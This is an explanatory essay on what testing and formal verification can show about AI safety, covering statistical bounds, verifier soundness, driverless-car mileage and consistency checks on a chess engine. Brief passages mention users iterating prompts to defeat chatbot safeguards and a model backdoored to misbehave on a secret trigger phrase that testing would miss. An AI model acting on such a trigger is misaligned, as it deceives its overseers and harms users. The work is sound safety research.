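# Testing, formal verification and AI safety: what it shows when no flaw is found

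## Claims about every input, and the tests and proofs that bear on them

Testing and formal verification are the two main ways engineers gather evidence that a computer system behaves as it should. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and checking the results. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a proof that a computer checks, that a model of the system meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. Both practices are decades older than today's AI, and engineers now also apply them to neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from many numerical weights that a training process adjusts, rather than from instructions that somebody wrote.

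Safety claims about AI systems tend to be universal. One example is the claim that a chatbot never explains how to make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt. Another is that a driving system never steers into a barrier, whatever the light. Both have the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a requirement S." A single input whose output violates S refutes such a claim, however many other inputs pass.

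Passing tests cannot by themselves prove that a system satisfies S on every input in X if some of those inputs remain untested. Suppose a system passes on a thousand inputs, and X contains at least one more. A second system could match the first on all thousand but violate S on an untested input. Both systems would produce the same test results, so the tester could not tell from the results alone which one they had.

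The best-known statement of the point comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970): "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." His August 1969 working paper, *Structured programming*, contains the same sentence and gives the reason, which is that a program accepts far too many different inputs for a sample of them to demonstrate that it is correct. Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, as the newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes.

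### A function with 4,096 inputs

Suppose a program controls the heater in an incubator. A sensor supplies a whole number r from 0 (cold) to 4,095 (hot), and the program returns the heater's power as a percentage, which is the larger of (3,000 − r)/30 and 0. The heater runs at full power when r is 0 and at half power when r is 1,500, and it is off when r is 3,000 or more.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) distinguishes it from verification, which concerns why the system meets or fails to meet the specification. In the heater example, the specification is that the power always lies between 0 and 100, and is 0 whenever the reading is 3,000 or more.

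A counterexample is an input on which the system breaks its specification. The program above has none. But suppose a programmer, while debugging, added a line that sets the power to 100 when r is exactly 3,210, and forgot to remove it. Then 3,210 is the only counterexample. For some specifications, a counterexample needs more than one input. "A warmer reading never gets more power" compares two readings, so each counterexample is a pair.

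A tester who tries a hundred readings at random will usually miss the forgotten line. In directed search, the tester chooses each new input to make a violation more likely. Here the tester might concentrate on readings around 3,000, where the heater is supposed to switch off, or keep moving towards whatever readings gave the most power. Neither approach helps much if the flaw affects only a single reading and the results for nearby readings give no sign of it. Aircraft and car engineers call this kind of search falsification. In a survey of ways to test safety-critical systems in simulation, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) list it separately from estimating the probability of failure. The two tasks are easy to confuse because both consist of running a simulator many times.

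With only 4,096 possible readings, though, the tester can try every one. If they all pass, the specification holds on every input, and the test log is a proof with 4,096 cases.

Someone who can read the program needs to consider only two cases. If r is 3,000 or more, then 3,000 − r is zero or negative, so the larger of 0 and 3,000 − r is 0. If r is less than 3,000, then 3,000 − r lies between 1 and 3,000, and dividing by 30 gives a power above 0 and no higher than 100. The same argument would work for a sensor with a billion possible readings, whereas the exhaustive test would take about 250,000 times as long. The argument also depends on the compiler translating the program faithfully and the processor dividing correctly, among other things. The assumptions a proof depends on in this way make up its trusted base.

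A verifier is a program that tries to find such a proof or a counterexample. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define soundness and completeness, the two standards by which researchers judge verifiers. A sound verifier never returns "true" for a false property, and a complete one returns "true" for every true property of the kind it handles, given enough time.

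Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. Suppose the incubator also has a fan whose power is r/30, capped at 100, and the heater and fan together must never draw more than 100. This property is true, because the two figures add up to exactly 100 at every reading. But a verifier that works out a separate range for each device calculates that each can reach 100, and so that the total might reach 200. It has to answer "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes the same problem in verifiers that compute bounds on a network's outputs. These verifiers are sound because the bounds are guaranteed to enclose the real values, but the bounds can be too loose to prove a true property.

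The opposite combination, complete but unsound, is less familiar. An example is a search that answers "true" whenever it fails to find a counterexample. Szász and colleagues point out that this procedure is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples and the search therefore answers "true" about it. The procedure is unsound because it can also answer "true" about a false property. If it tried a hundred random readings and missed 3,210, it would answer "true" about the faulty heater program. Anyone who reads "we found no violations" as "there are none" is using this kind of unsound verifier.

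### How many inputs there are

Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Hardware has since improved enough to make that test feasible, but testing learned models on every input remains out of reach even at a billion runs a second, as the table shows.

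| What the system accepts | Number of inputs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| An incubator reading | 4,096 | 4 microseconds |
| Four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 | 64^4, about 17 million | 0.02 seconds |
| A pair of 27-bit integers | 2^54, about 1.8 × 10^16 | about 7 months |
| A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^500 | more than 10^483 years |
| A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels | 256^784, about 10^1888 | more than 10^1871 years |

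An image of 28 by 28 pixels is about big enough for one handwritten digit. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read text, and 100 tokens is a short paragraph.

Nearly all of those 10^1888 images are noise that nobody would ever show to a classifier, but restricting the claim to sensible images still leaves too many to test. If each pixel in one photograph of a digit can become one shade lighter, become one shade darker, or stay the same, there are up to 3^784 possible images, about 10^374, which all look the same to a person. Researchers who verify image classifiers usually work with such neighbourhoods of similar images. Szász and colleagues describe the standard problem as proving that every input within a small distance of a given one receives the same label.

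The second row of the table describes a real experiment, which shows roughly where exhaustive testing of a learned model becomes infeasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They ran the models on every possible sequence. Average accuracy was 0.9992, or an average of about 13,000 wrong answers per model. So even on a task this simple, the claim "right on every input" was false for the typical model, though the exhaustive test did prove its exact accuracy. Four numbers was the longest sequence they could feasibly test this way, since a fifth would have multiplied the work by at least 64.

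Claims about every input matter, even though a system will meet only a small fraction of its possible inputs, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will meet. Dijkstra made this argument about his multiplier, which in its whole working life would perform practically none of the multiplications it was built for. He added that programmers want to write "the product" without worrying about particular numbers. With AI systems, there is often also the risk that somebody is choosing inputs to cause a failure, as users do when they try to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards. A bad prompt that ordinary users would hit once in a billion conversations is still a risk if one hostile user can find it and post it online.

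### What changes when nobody wrote the program

In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra argued that as long as a mechanism is a black box, trying all its inputs is the only way to be convinced that it is correct. An engineer who can see inside can reason from the structure that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, even when there are too many to test. The two-case proof for the heater does this. Anyone who holds a trained network's weights can also look inside it, but what they find is hard to reason about in this way.

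A neural network has no design that people could review line by line. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), who built *DeepXplore*, an early system for testing neural networks, pointed out that ordinary developers specify a program's logic directly, while developers of networks influence the rules only through the training data and the architecture, and mostly do not know what the rules are. Testers of ordinary software often check what share of the code their tests have executed. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues examined, one randomly picked input executed all of the code, because the code is arithmetic that runs in the same way for every input. This check therefore can't separate a good network from a dangerous one, since the difference between them is in the weights.

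Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover readable mechanisms from those weights. Two of the leading groups have adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that could help safety within about 18 months. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, that would be a large step, but knowing what each neuron responds to still falls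 short of an argument that covers every input, like the two-case argument for the heater.

Most of what a network does also has no written specification. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) compares two checks to illustrate this. A machine can decide whether a temperature is below 24 degrees by comparing numbers, but to decide whether "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France, it must interpret the question and know something about the world. Deciding whether an answer is biased or appropriate is even harder, since competent people disagree. Some AI systems do have exact rules to obey, such as a chess program or a controller that turns measured distances into speeds. A chatbot mostly does not, which makes testing difficult as well as proof, because a tester who cannot tell which answer is right cannot mark the test. One way around this is a consistency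 check, which compares several of a model's outputs with one another.

A tester who has seen the heater program work at r = 1,000 has good grounds for expecting it to work at 1,001, because the code puts both readings through the same formula. A network can treat similar inputs very differently. Pei and colleagues found a road image for which Nvidia's DAVE-2 driving network correctly turned left, but when given a slightly darker version of the same image, it turned right, into the guardrail. Most image networks are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the pixels will barely move the raw output. But continuity alone does not determine how small the change must be, and the answer can differ from one image to the next.

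DAVE-2 is an old and simple network, but more recent systems also fail to meet a related expectation, that a system which handles a hard case will handle an easier one. Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which AI driving agents handled a complex situation, then failed after the experimenters removed some of the surrounding vehicles. These results weaken the case for testing only the worst cases and assuming that the system will handle the rest.

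So the usual reasons for generalizing from a few tests to many inputs are weak when the inputs are most numerous. Developers still test, and they release systems after long searches that find no flaws. The support such a search gives to a claim about untested inputs depends on its detection probability, the chance that it would have found a flaw if one existed.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that formal verification gives guarantees that testing cannot, but that it scales badly and often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning. A developer with a limited budget therefore needs to know how the two methods compare on the same system, including which flaws each would catch that the other would miss.

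It is also possible to prove something about an AI system without proving anything about its neural network. Suppose a network replaces the heater's formula, and one ordinary line of code after it sets the power to 0 whenever the reading is 3,000 or more. The heater is then provably off at those readings, whatever the network outputs. The network is the learned core of this system, and the line of code is a verified wrapper around it. Other proofs about surrounding software depend on a stated assumption about how the core behaves, which engineers call a contract. Neither kind of proof establishes how the network itself behaves. The proof about the incubator's heater would still hold if the network never turned the heater on, even at low readings.

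## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a developer tries a million prompts on a chatbot, each 100 tokens long, and the chatbot never gives a forbidden answer. There are about 10^500 prompts of that length, so the developer has tried one in every 10^494. Even with such a tiny fraction tested, the result may still be useful evidence for the claim that the chatbot is safe on every prompt.

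The premises of this argument are true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a tiny sample can be very likely to find some kinds of flaw.

### Bayes' rule for an unsuccessful search

Let p be the probability, before the search, that the system has a flaw. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would find a flaw if there were one. Assume also that the search never reports a flaw that isn't there. Then the search can come up empty in two ways. Either the system has a flaw and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the system has no flaw, which has probability 1 − p. The two add up to 1 − pd. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first by the total. So the probability of a flaw after an unsuccessful search is

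p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has a flaw, and a search with a detection probability of 0.9 finds nothing, that chance falls to 9%. With a detection probability of 0.1, it falls only to 47%.

| Probability of a flaw before the search | After, if d = 0.1 | After, if d = 0.5 | After, if d = 0.9 | After, if d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
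| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

The formula does not include the number of possible inputs or the fraction that the tester tried. These matter only if they affect d. In the special case where a flaw affects a single input and the tester picks inputs at random, d is exactly the fraction of inputs tried. A hundred random readings from the incubator's 4,096 have a 2.4% chance of including the faulty reading, 3,210. A tester who began with a 50% probability that there was a flaw would end at 49.4% after finding none.

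Suppose a flaw affects 1% of the prompts a tester might draw. A thousand random prompts miss it only if they all come from the other 99%, which has probability 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The tester therefore has a more than 99.99% chance of detecting the flaw, despite having tried only one in 10^497 of the possible prompts.

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence using a likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of evidence by comparing how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses. For a search that finds nothing, the ratio is 1/(1 − d), where d is the probability that the search would find a flaw if there were one. If d is 0.9, finding nothing is ten times as probable without a flaw as with one, and if d is 0.1, only 1.1 times. By this measure the slogan is false whenever d is above zero, although the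 evidence may be too weak to matter.

Sober uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington to show what happens when d is zero. Someone fishes a lake with a net that lets every fish shorter than ten inches escape. However long they fish, the lack of small fish in the catch is no evidence that the lake has none. English test prompts likewise cannot reveal the flaw in a safeguard that fails only in Welsh.

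Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, asks for more than a shift in probability. In her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, a claim is severely tested to the extent that it has passed a test that probably would have found flaws if there were any. Mayo stresses that a claim can be probable and still be badly tested. Suppose a developer is 99% sure that a model has no flaw, then runs a search with a detection probability (d) of 0.1 and finds nothing. The developer is now 99.1% sure, but held nearly all of that confidence before the search, and someone who does not share the developer's initial opinion has little reason to adopt it. The bottom row of the table shows the opposite case, in which a severe test (d = 0.9) leaves a sceptic only 47% sure that there is no flaw. Bayesians and followers of Mayo disagree about what probability is for, but both need to know d, which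 testers can estimate, for instance, by planting known flaws and counting how many the search finds.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer disputes the view that missing evidence counts only when the search was likely to succeed. He points out that scientists who study the deep past reason from missing evidence even when they had little expectation of finding any. He argues that this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. A weak search for flaws may be worth running for a similar reason, since a tester who finds nothing can go on to ask why, but the failure to find a flaw does not justify more confidence that the system is safe.

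### Where the argument from coverage still holds

When a system may have flaws of many sizes, d is an average over them. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance of no flaw, a 25% chance of a flaw that shows on one input in a hundred, and a 25% chance of a flaw that shows on one input in a billion. Ten thousand random inputs without a failure practically rule out the common flaw but are almost no evidence against the rare one. The probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 33%. Another ten thousand clean inputs leave it at 33%, because they too had little chance of triggering the rare flaw.

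A search can check hundreds of millions of cases without finding a counterexample to a false claim. A famous example from mathematics concerns whether a whole number has an odd or an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3, has three, and 1 has none, which counts as even. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that a counterexample had to exist, and Minoru Tanaka identified the smallest one in 1980.

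Anyone checking the cases in order would have seen more than 906 million successes in a row, but these were far from independent trials. The conjecture depends on the difference between two running totals, which changes by only one at each step, so if it holds by a wide margin at one n, it must also hold for a long stretch afterwards.

Picking values at random would have worked better here. The conjecture fails for most n between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079, so 20,000 values picked at random below a billion would have had about a 97% chance of including a failure. But nobody in 1919 had any reason to choose a billion as the limit, and if the first failure had come at 10^30, random picks below a billion would have found nothing.

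So the argument from coverage still holds when a flaw may be extremely rare or may lie outside the area searched. For example, someone may have trained a chatbot to misbehave when a prompt contains one secret phrase. Finding no misbehavior on ordinary prompts, in any number a developer could run, would hardly change the odds that such a phrase exists.

### Bounding the failure rate

Random testing is much better at supporting a weaker claim, that failures are rare. Let q be the failure rate, meaning the chance that the system fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. If a tester draws n such inputs independently, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − q)^n. To find the largest rate that could plausibly produce a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for q:

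(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean run would have happened less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, although someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely would put that probability at about 95%.

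The 3/n bound does not depend on the size of the input space. Three hundred tests without a failure support the same bound for a chatbot with 10^500 possible prompts as for a program with a million possible inputs. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in India as in Iceland. The size matters only if the tests cover a sizeable share of the possible inputs, in which case the true bound is a little lower than 3/n.

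A low failure rate can still mean many failures. Suppose a developer draws 100,000 queries from the kind of traffic a chatbot will get, and finds no failures. The bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If users then send a billion queries, the bound allows 30,000 failures. The real number might be zero, and the test gives no reason to expect as many as 30,000, but it doesn't rule out that many. A flaw that shows up once in ten million queries would cause about a hundred failures in the billion, and the test would have had only a 1% chance of finding it. To show with 95% confidence that a billion queries will produce no more than one failure on average, the developer would need to test three billion queries and find no failures.

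### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is less excessive than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

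Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude when software has run for some time without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and applied Bayes' rule. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the software runs another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance is one in two for another thousand hours, one in ten for another 9,000, and about one in a thousand for another million. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer must first see the software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

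An observer who is already confident in a system needs less testing, but most of the final confidence then comes from something other than the tests. In one example, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours, and the tester can run the system for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe that the system meets the goal before testing starts. A developer's good record does not justify that much confidence. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give a 92% chance, which is far short of what an airliner needs.

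Fixing the bugs found in testing brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

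In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They add that engineers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

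Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolation. They took failure data from six programs, fitted a trend to the fall in the failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue indefinitely. Even so, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for AI. The testing time depends on how many inputs the system handles during a mission and how long each takes to test. A flight controller handles ten or more a second. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run it on a new input every tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. They thought few real systems would qualify, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and because somebody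 has to decide whether each answer is right.

Computers have become far cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but thought this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers were trustworthy. If an automatic grader notices only half of a chatbot's harmful answers, 100,000 queries without a reported failure support a bound of 6 in 100,000 instead of 3. If the grader never recognizes a certain kind of harmful answer, the queries support no bound on that kind.

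Littlewood and Strigini also complained that other writers said they had set fixed limits on what testing could show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, when they had set none. The lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on how much testing they can pay for and how confident they want to be.

### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock did a well-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

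That is the most favourable case, since it assumes that nobody dies. One death would raise the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

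A decade later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has almost reached that figure. It says that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

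This is strong evidence that the cars crash less often, on average, than people driving on similar streets. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it has published the data, and an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, where there was little data, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

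Waymo's record does not show that its cars cause fewer deaths, even though its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their 275 million miles had to be free of deaths, and Waymo does not say that its miles were. It includes deaths in its serious-injury category and gives no separate figure, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. Even with no deaths, Waymo's mileage would be just short of the distance needed for 95% confidence. The 1.09 figure is also an average for all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas, none of which gets much snow.

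The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each, and that it uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is safe. So the record describes the average performance of a series of systems. It is only indirect evidence about the next version, and it can't show that any given version will never steer into a barrier.

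### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs in a test. Testers usually know more than that, and researchers have tried to use the extra information to make better estimates.

One method comes from the codebreaker Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. A biologist who has caught n butterflies can use it to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet caught. The Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. The reason is that a butterfly picked at random from the collection has an f₁/n chance of being the only one of its species, in which case it would have been a new species if it had been caught last.

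Marcel Böhme, a software security researcher, applied this to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on many automatically generated inputs. The inputs correspond to butterflies, and the parts of the program they exercise to species. If a million inputs have exercised 5,000 parts, 20 of them only once, the chance that the next input reaches a new part is about 20 in a million. If the tester also counts each kind of crash as a species, every input that reveals a new bug also reveals a new species, so the chance of a new bug is at most the chance of a new species. Böhme calls the chance of a new bug the residual risk of stopping.

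After a million clean inputs, the rule of three gives a lower number, 3 in a million. But Good-Turing also indicates whether the search is still finding new behaviour, which a count of clean runs can't show. If f₁ stays high, the program has plenty of behaviour left to explore.

Many modern fuzzers complicate the estimate because they adapt during a run, by concentrating on inputs similar to those that recently reached something new. The inputs then no longer come from one fixed distribution. In 2021 Böhme and two colleagues found that the standard estimates greatly understate the risk for such fuzzers, and they proposed corrected ones. An engineer who relied on the standard estimates might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer than expected to reach the intended level of risk.

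Applying the method to a neural network requires a new definition of species. Pei and colleagues found that a single input runs all of the code in most of the networks they examined, so counting the parts of the code that each input runs is no use for those networks.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a forecasting method for language models. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same query can get a refusal ninety-nine times and a harmful answer the hundredth. The chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. A tester who runs each query once may see only passes, but measuring the elicitation probabilities shows how likely the worst queries are to fail and how fast the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows.

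The method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in a thousand has one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent went from −6 to −4, so it shrank by a third. The straight line means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, although the highest probability in the test of a thousand queries was only 0.01%.

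Jones and colleagues tested this method on two Anthropic models from 2024 and their base versions. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, modified to be helpful with any request, write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the highest probabilities observed. Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time.

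The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by more than three on average. Most of these errors were in very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too high is safer than forecasting too low, because a low forecast gives people false reassurance.

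In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, rather than generating thousands of answers to each query. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

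The experiments also show why queries other than the worst one matter. If many queries each have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, one of them may well succeed, even though none works reliably. For example, if each of a thousand independent attempts has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

The extrapolation goes up to two or three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Jones and colleagues think it could extend to billions of queries, but they did not check this because they would have had to run that many. The method also assumes that the worst queries in use are more extreme examples of the worst queries in the test. A secret trigger phrase would not affect the line, because ordinary queries would have the same elicitation probabilities whether or not the model had such a trigger.

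### Other inputs, hostile users and changed models

All of these estimates assume that the inputs in use resemble those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

If 100 of the 100,000 clean queries were in Welsh, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for Welsh queries. This hardly matters as long as Welsh stays at a thousandth of the traffic. But if the developer then launches the chatbot in Wales and Welsh grows to a fifth of the traffic, the test can no longer exclude an overall failure rate of 0.6%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. That rate is 200 times the original bound and would mean six million failures in a billion queries.

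Users who look for failures change the inputs much more drastically. The rule of three limits how often someone hits a failure by chance, but someone who wants a forbidden answer does not draw prompts at random. They try one, see how the chatbot responds, adjust it and try again, and they can reuse any prompt that works. For those users the failure rate might be close to 100%, even if a test on ordinary traffic found no failures. Jones and colleagues restrict their claims accordingly. They simulated attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers, and the only difference they studied between test and deployment queries was their number.

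Changes to the system can also make earlier test results out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's view that the conclusion of the RAND calculation was right, assuming that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Developers of AI systems change them all the time, and a new round of training can alter a model's answers to prompts unrelated to the purpose of the training.

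Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can do any amount of harm, and that the only way they could see to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. Strictly speaking, then, the count of clean tests returns to zero after every change, unless there is some other reason to think the change was harmless.

Rerunning the old tests doesn't restore the count of failure-free tests either, if the developer used them to make the repair. Suppose a chatbot fails on 40 prompts out of 100,000, and the developer trains it on those 40 until it refuses them all. A second run of the same 100,000 prompts may well produce no failures, but the rule of three doesn't apply to that run. The rule requires the tester to draw the prompts independently of the system, and the developer trained this system on the prompts it had failed. The chatbot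 may still fail on 40 out of 100,000 new prompts.

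## Checking for inconsistency when the right answer is unknown

Counting the tests a system passes only works if somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones, and for many questions nobody can. A chess engine may score a position that no grandmaster could judge reliably. A language model may estimate the probability of an election result ten years away, or recommend bail in a case that would divide a panel of judges.

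A consistency check can find errors when the right answer is unknown, because it compares a model's outputs with one another. Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team has to get through the group stage to win, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The tester can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing anything about the team, but the check doesn't show which.

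In general, the tester needs a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, where the correct answers must satisfy Q whenever the inputs satisfy P. If the inputs satisfy P but the outputs break Q, at least one output is wrong. One specification for the incubator heater, "a warmer reading never gets more power", has this form. P holds when the second reading is warmer than the first, and Q holds when the second power level is no higher than the first.

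Software testers call the method metamorphic testing. The name comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which uses the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a network. It is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. If the route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. The paper shows that both checks expose a one-line bug in a small example.

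### Chess positions that should get the same score

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using the method on AI systems whose decisions people are not good enough to judge. Their main example was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela scores a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw.

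They ran three checks on 400,000 positions from master-level games. Swapping White's and Black's situations should leave the score unchanged. A player's prospects should also stay the same when they play their only legal move, or when they play the move Leela recommends. A fourth check was to rotate or reflect the board, which makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Such positions are rare in real games, so they generated 200,000 at random.

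| Check | Differs by more than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Only 0.03% of the recommended moves, about 120 of 400,000, changed the score by more than that. In one position from a real game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it put the chance at 0%, because the move allowed White to go for checkmate. The smallest differences matter less, because some drift in the score is legitimate as the game goes on and the outcome becomes less uncertain. Fluri and colleagues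 did not count this drift as failure.

Leela chooses moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more of them. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 positions to 3,200, cut the recommended-move violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Differences above 0.05, for instance, fell from 19.5% to 6.5%.
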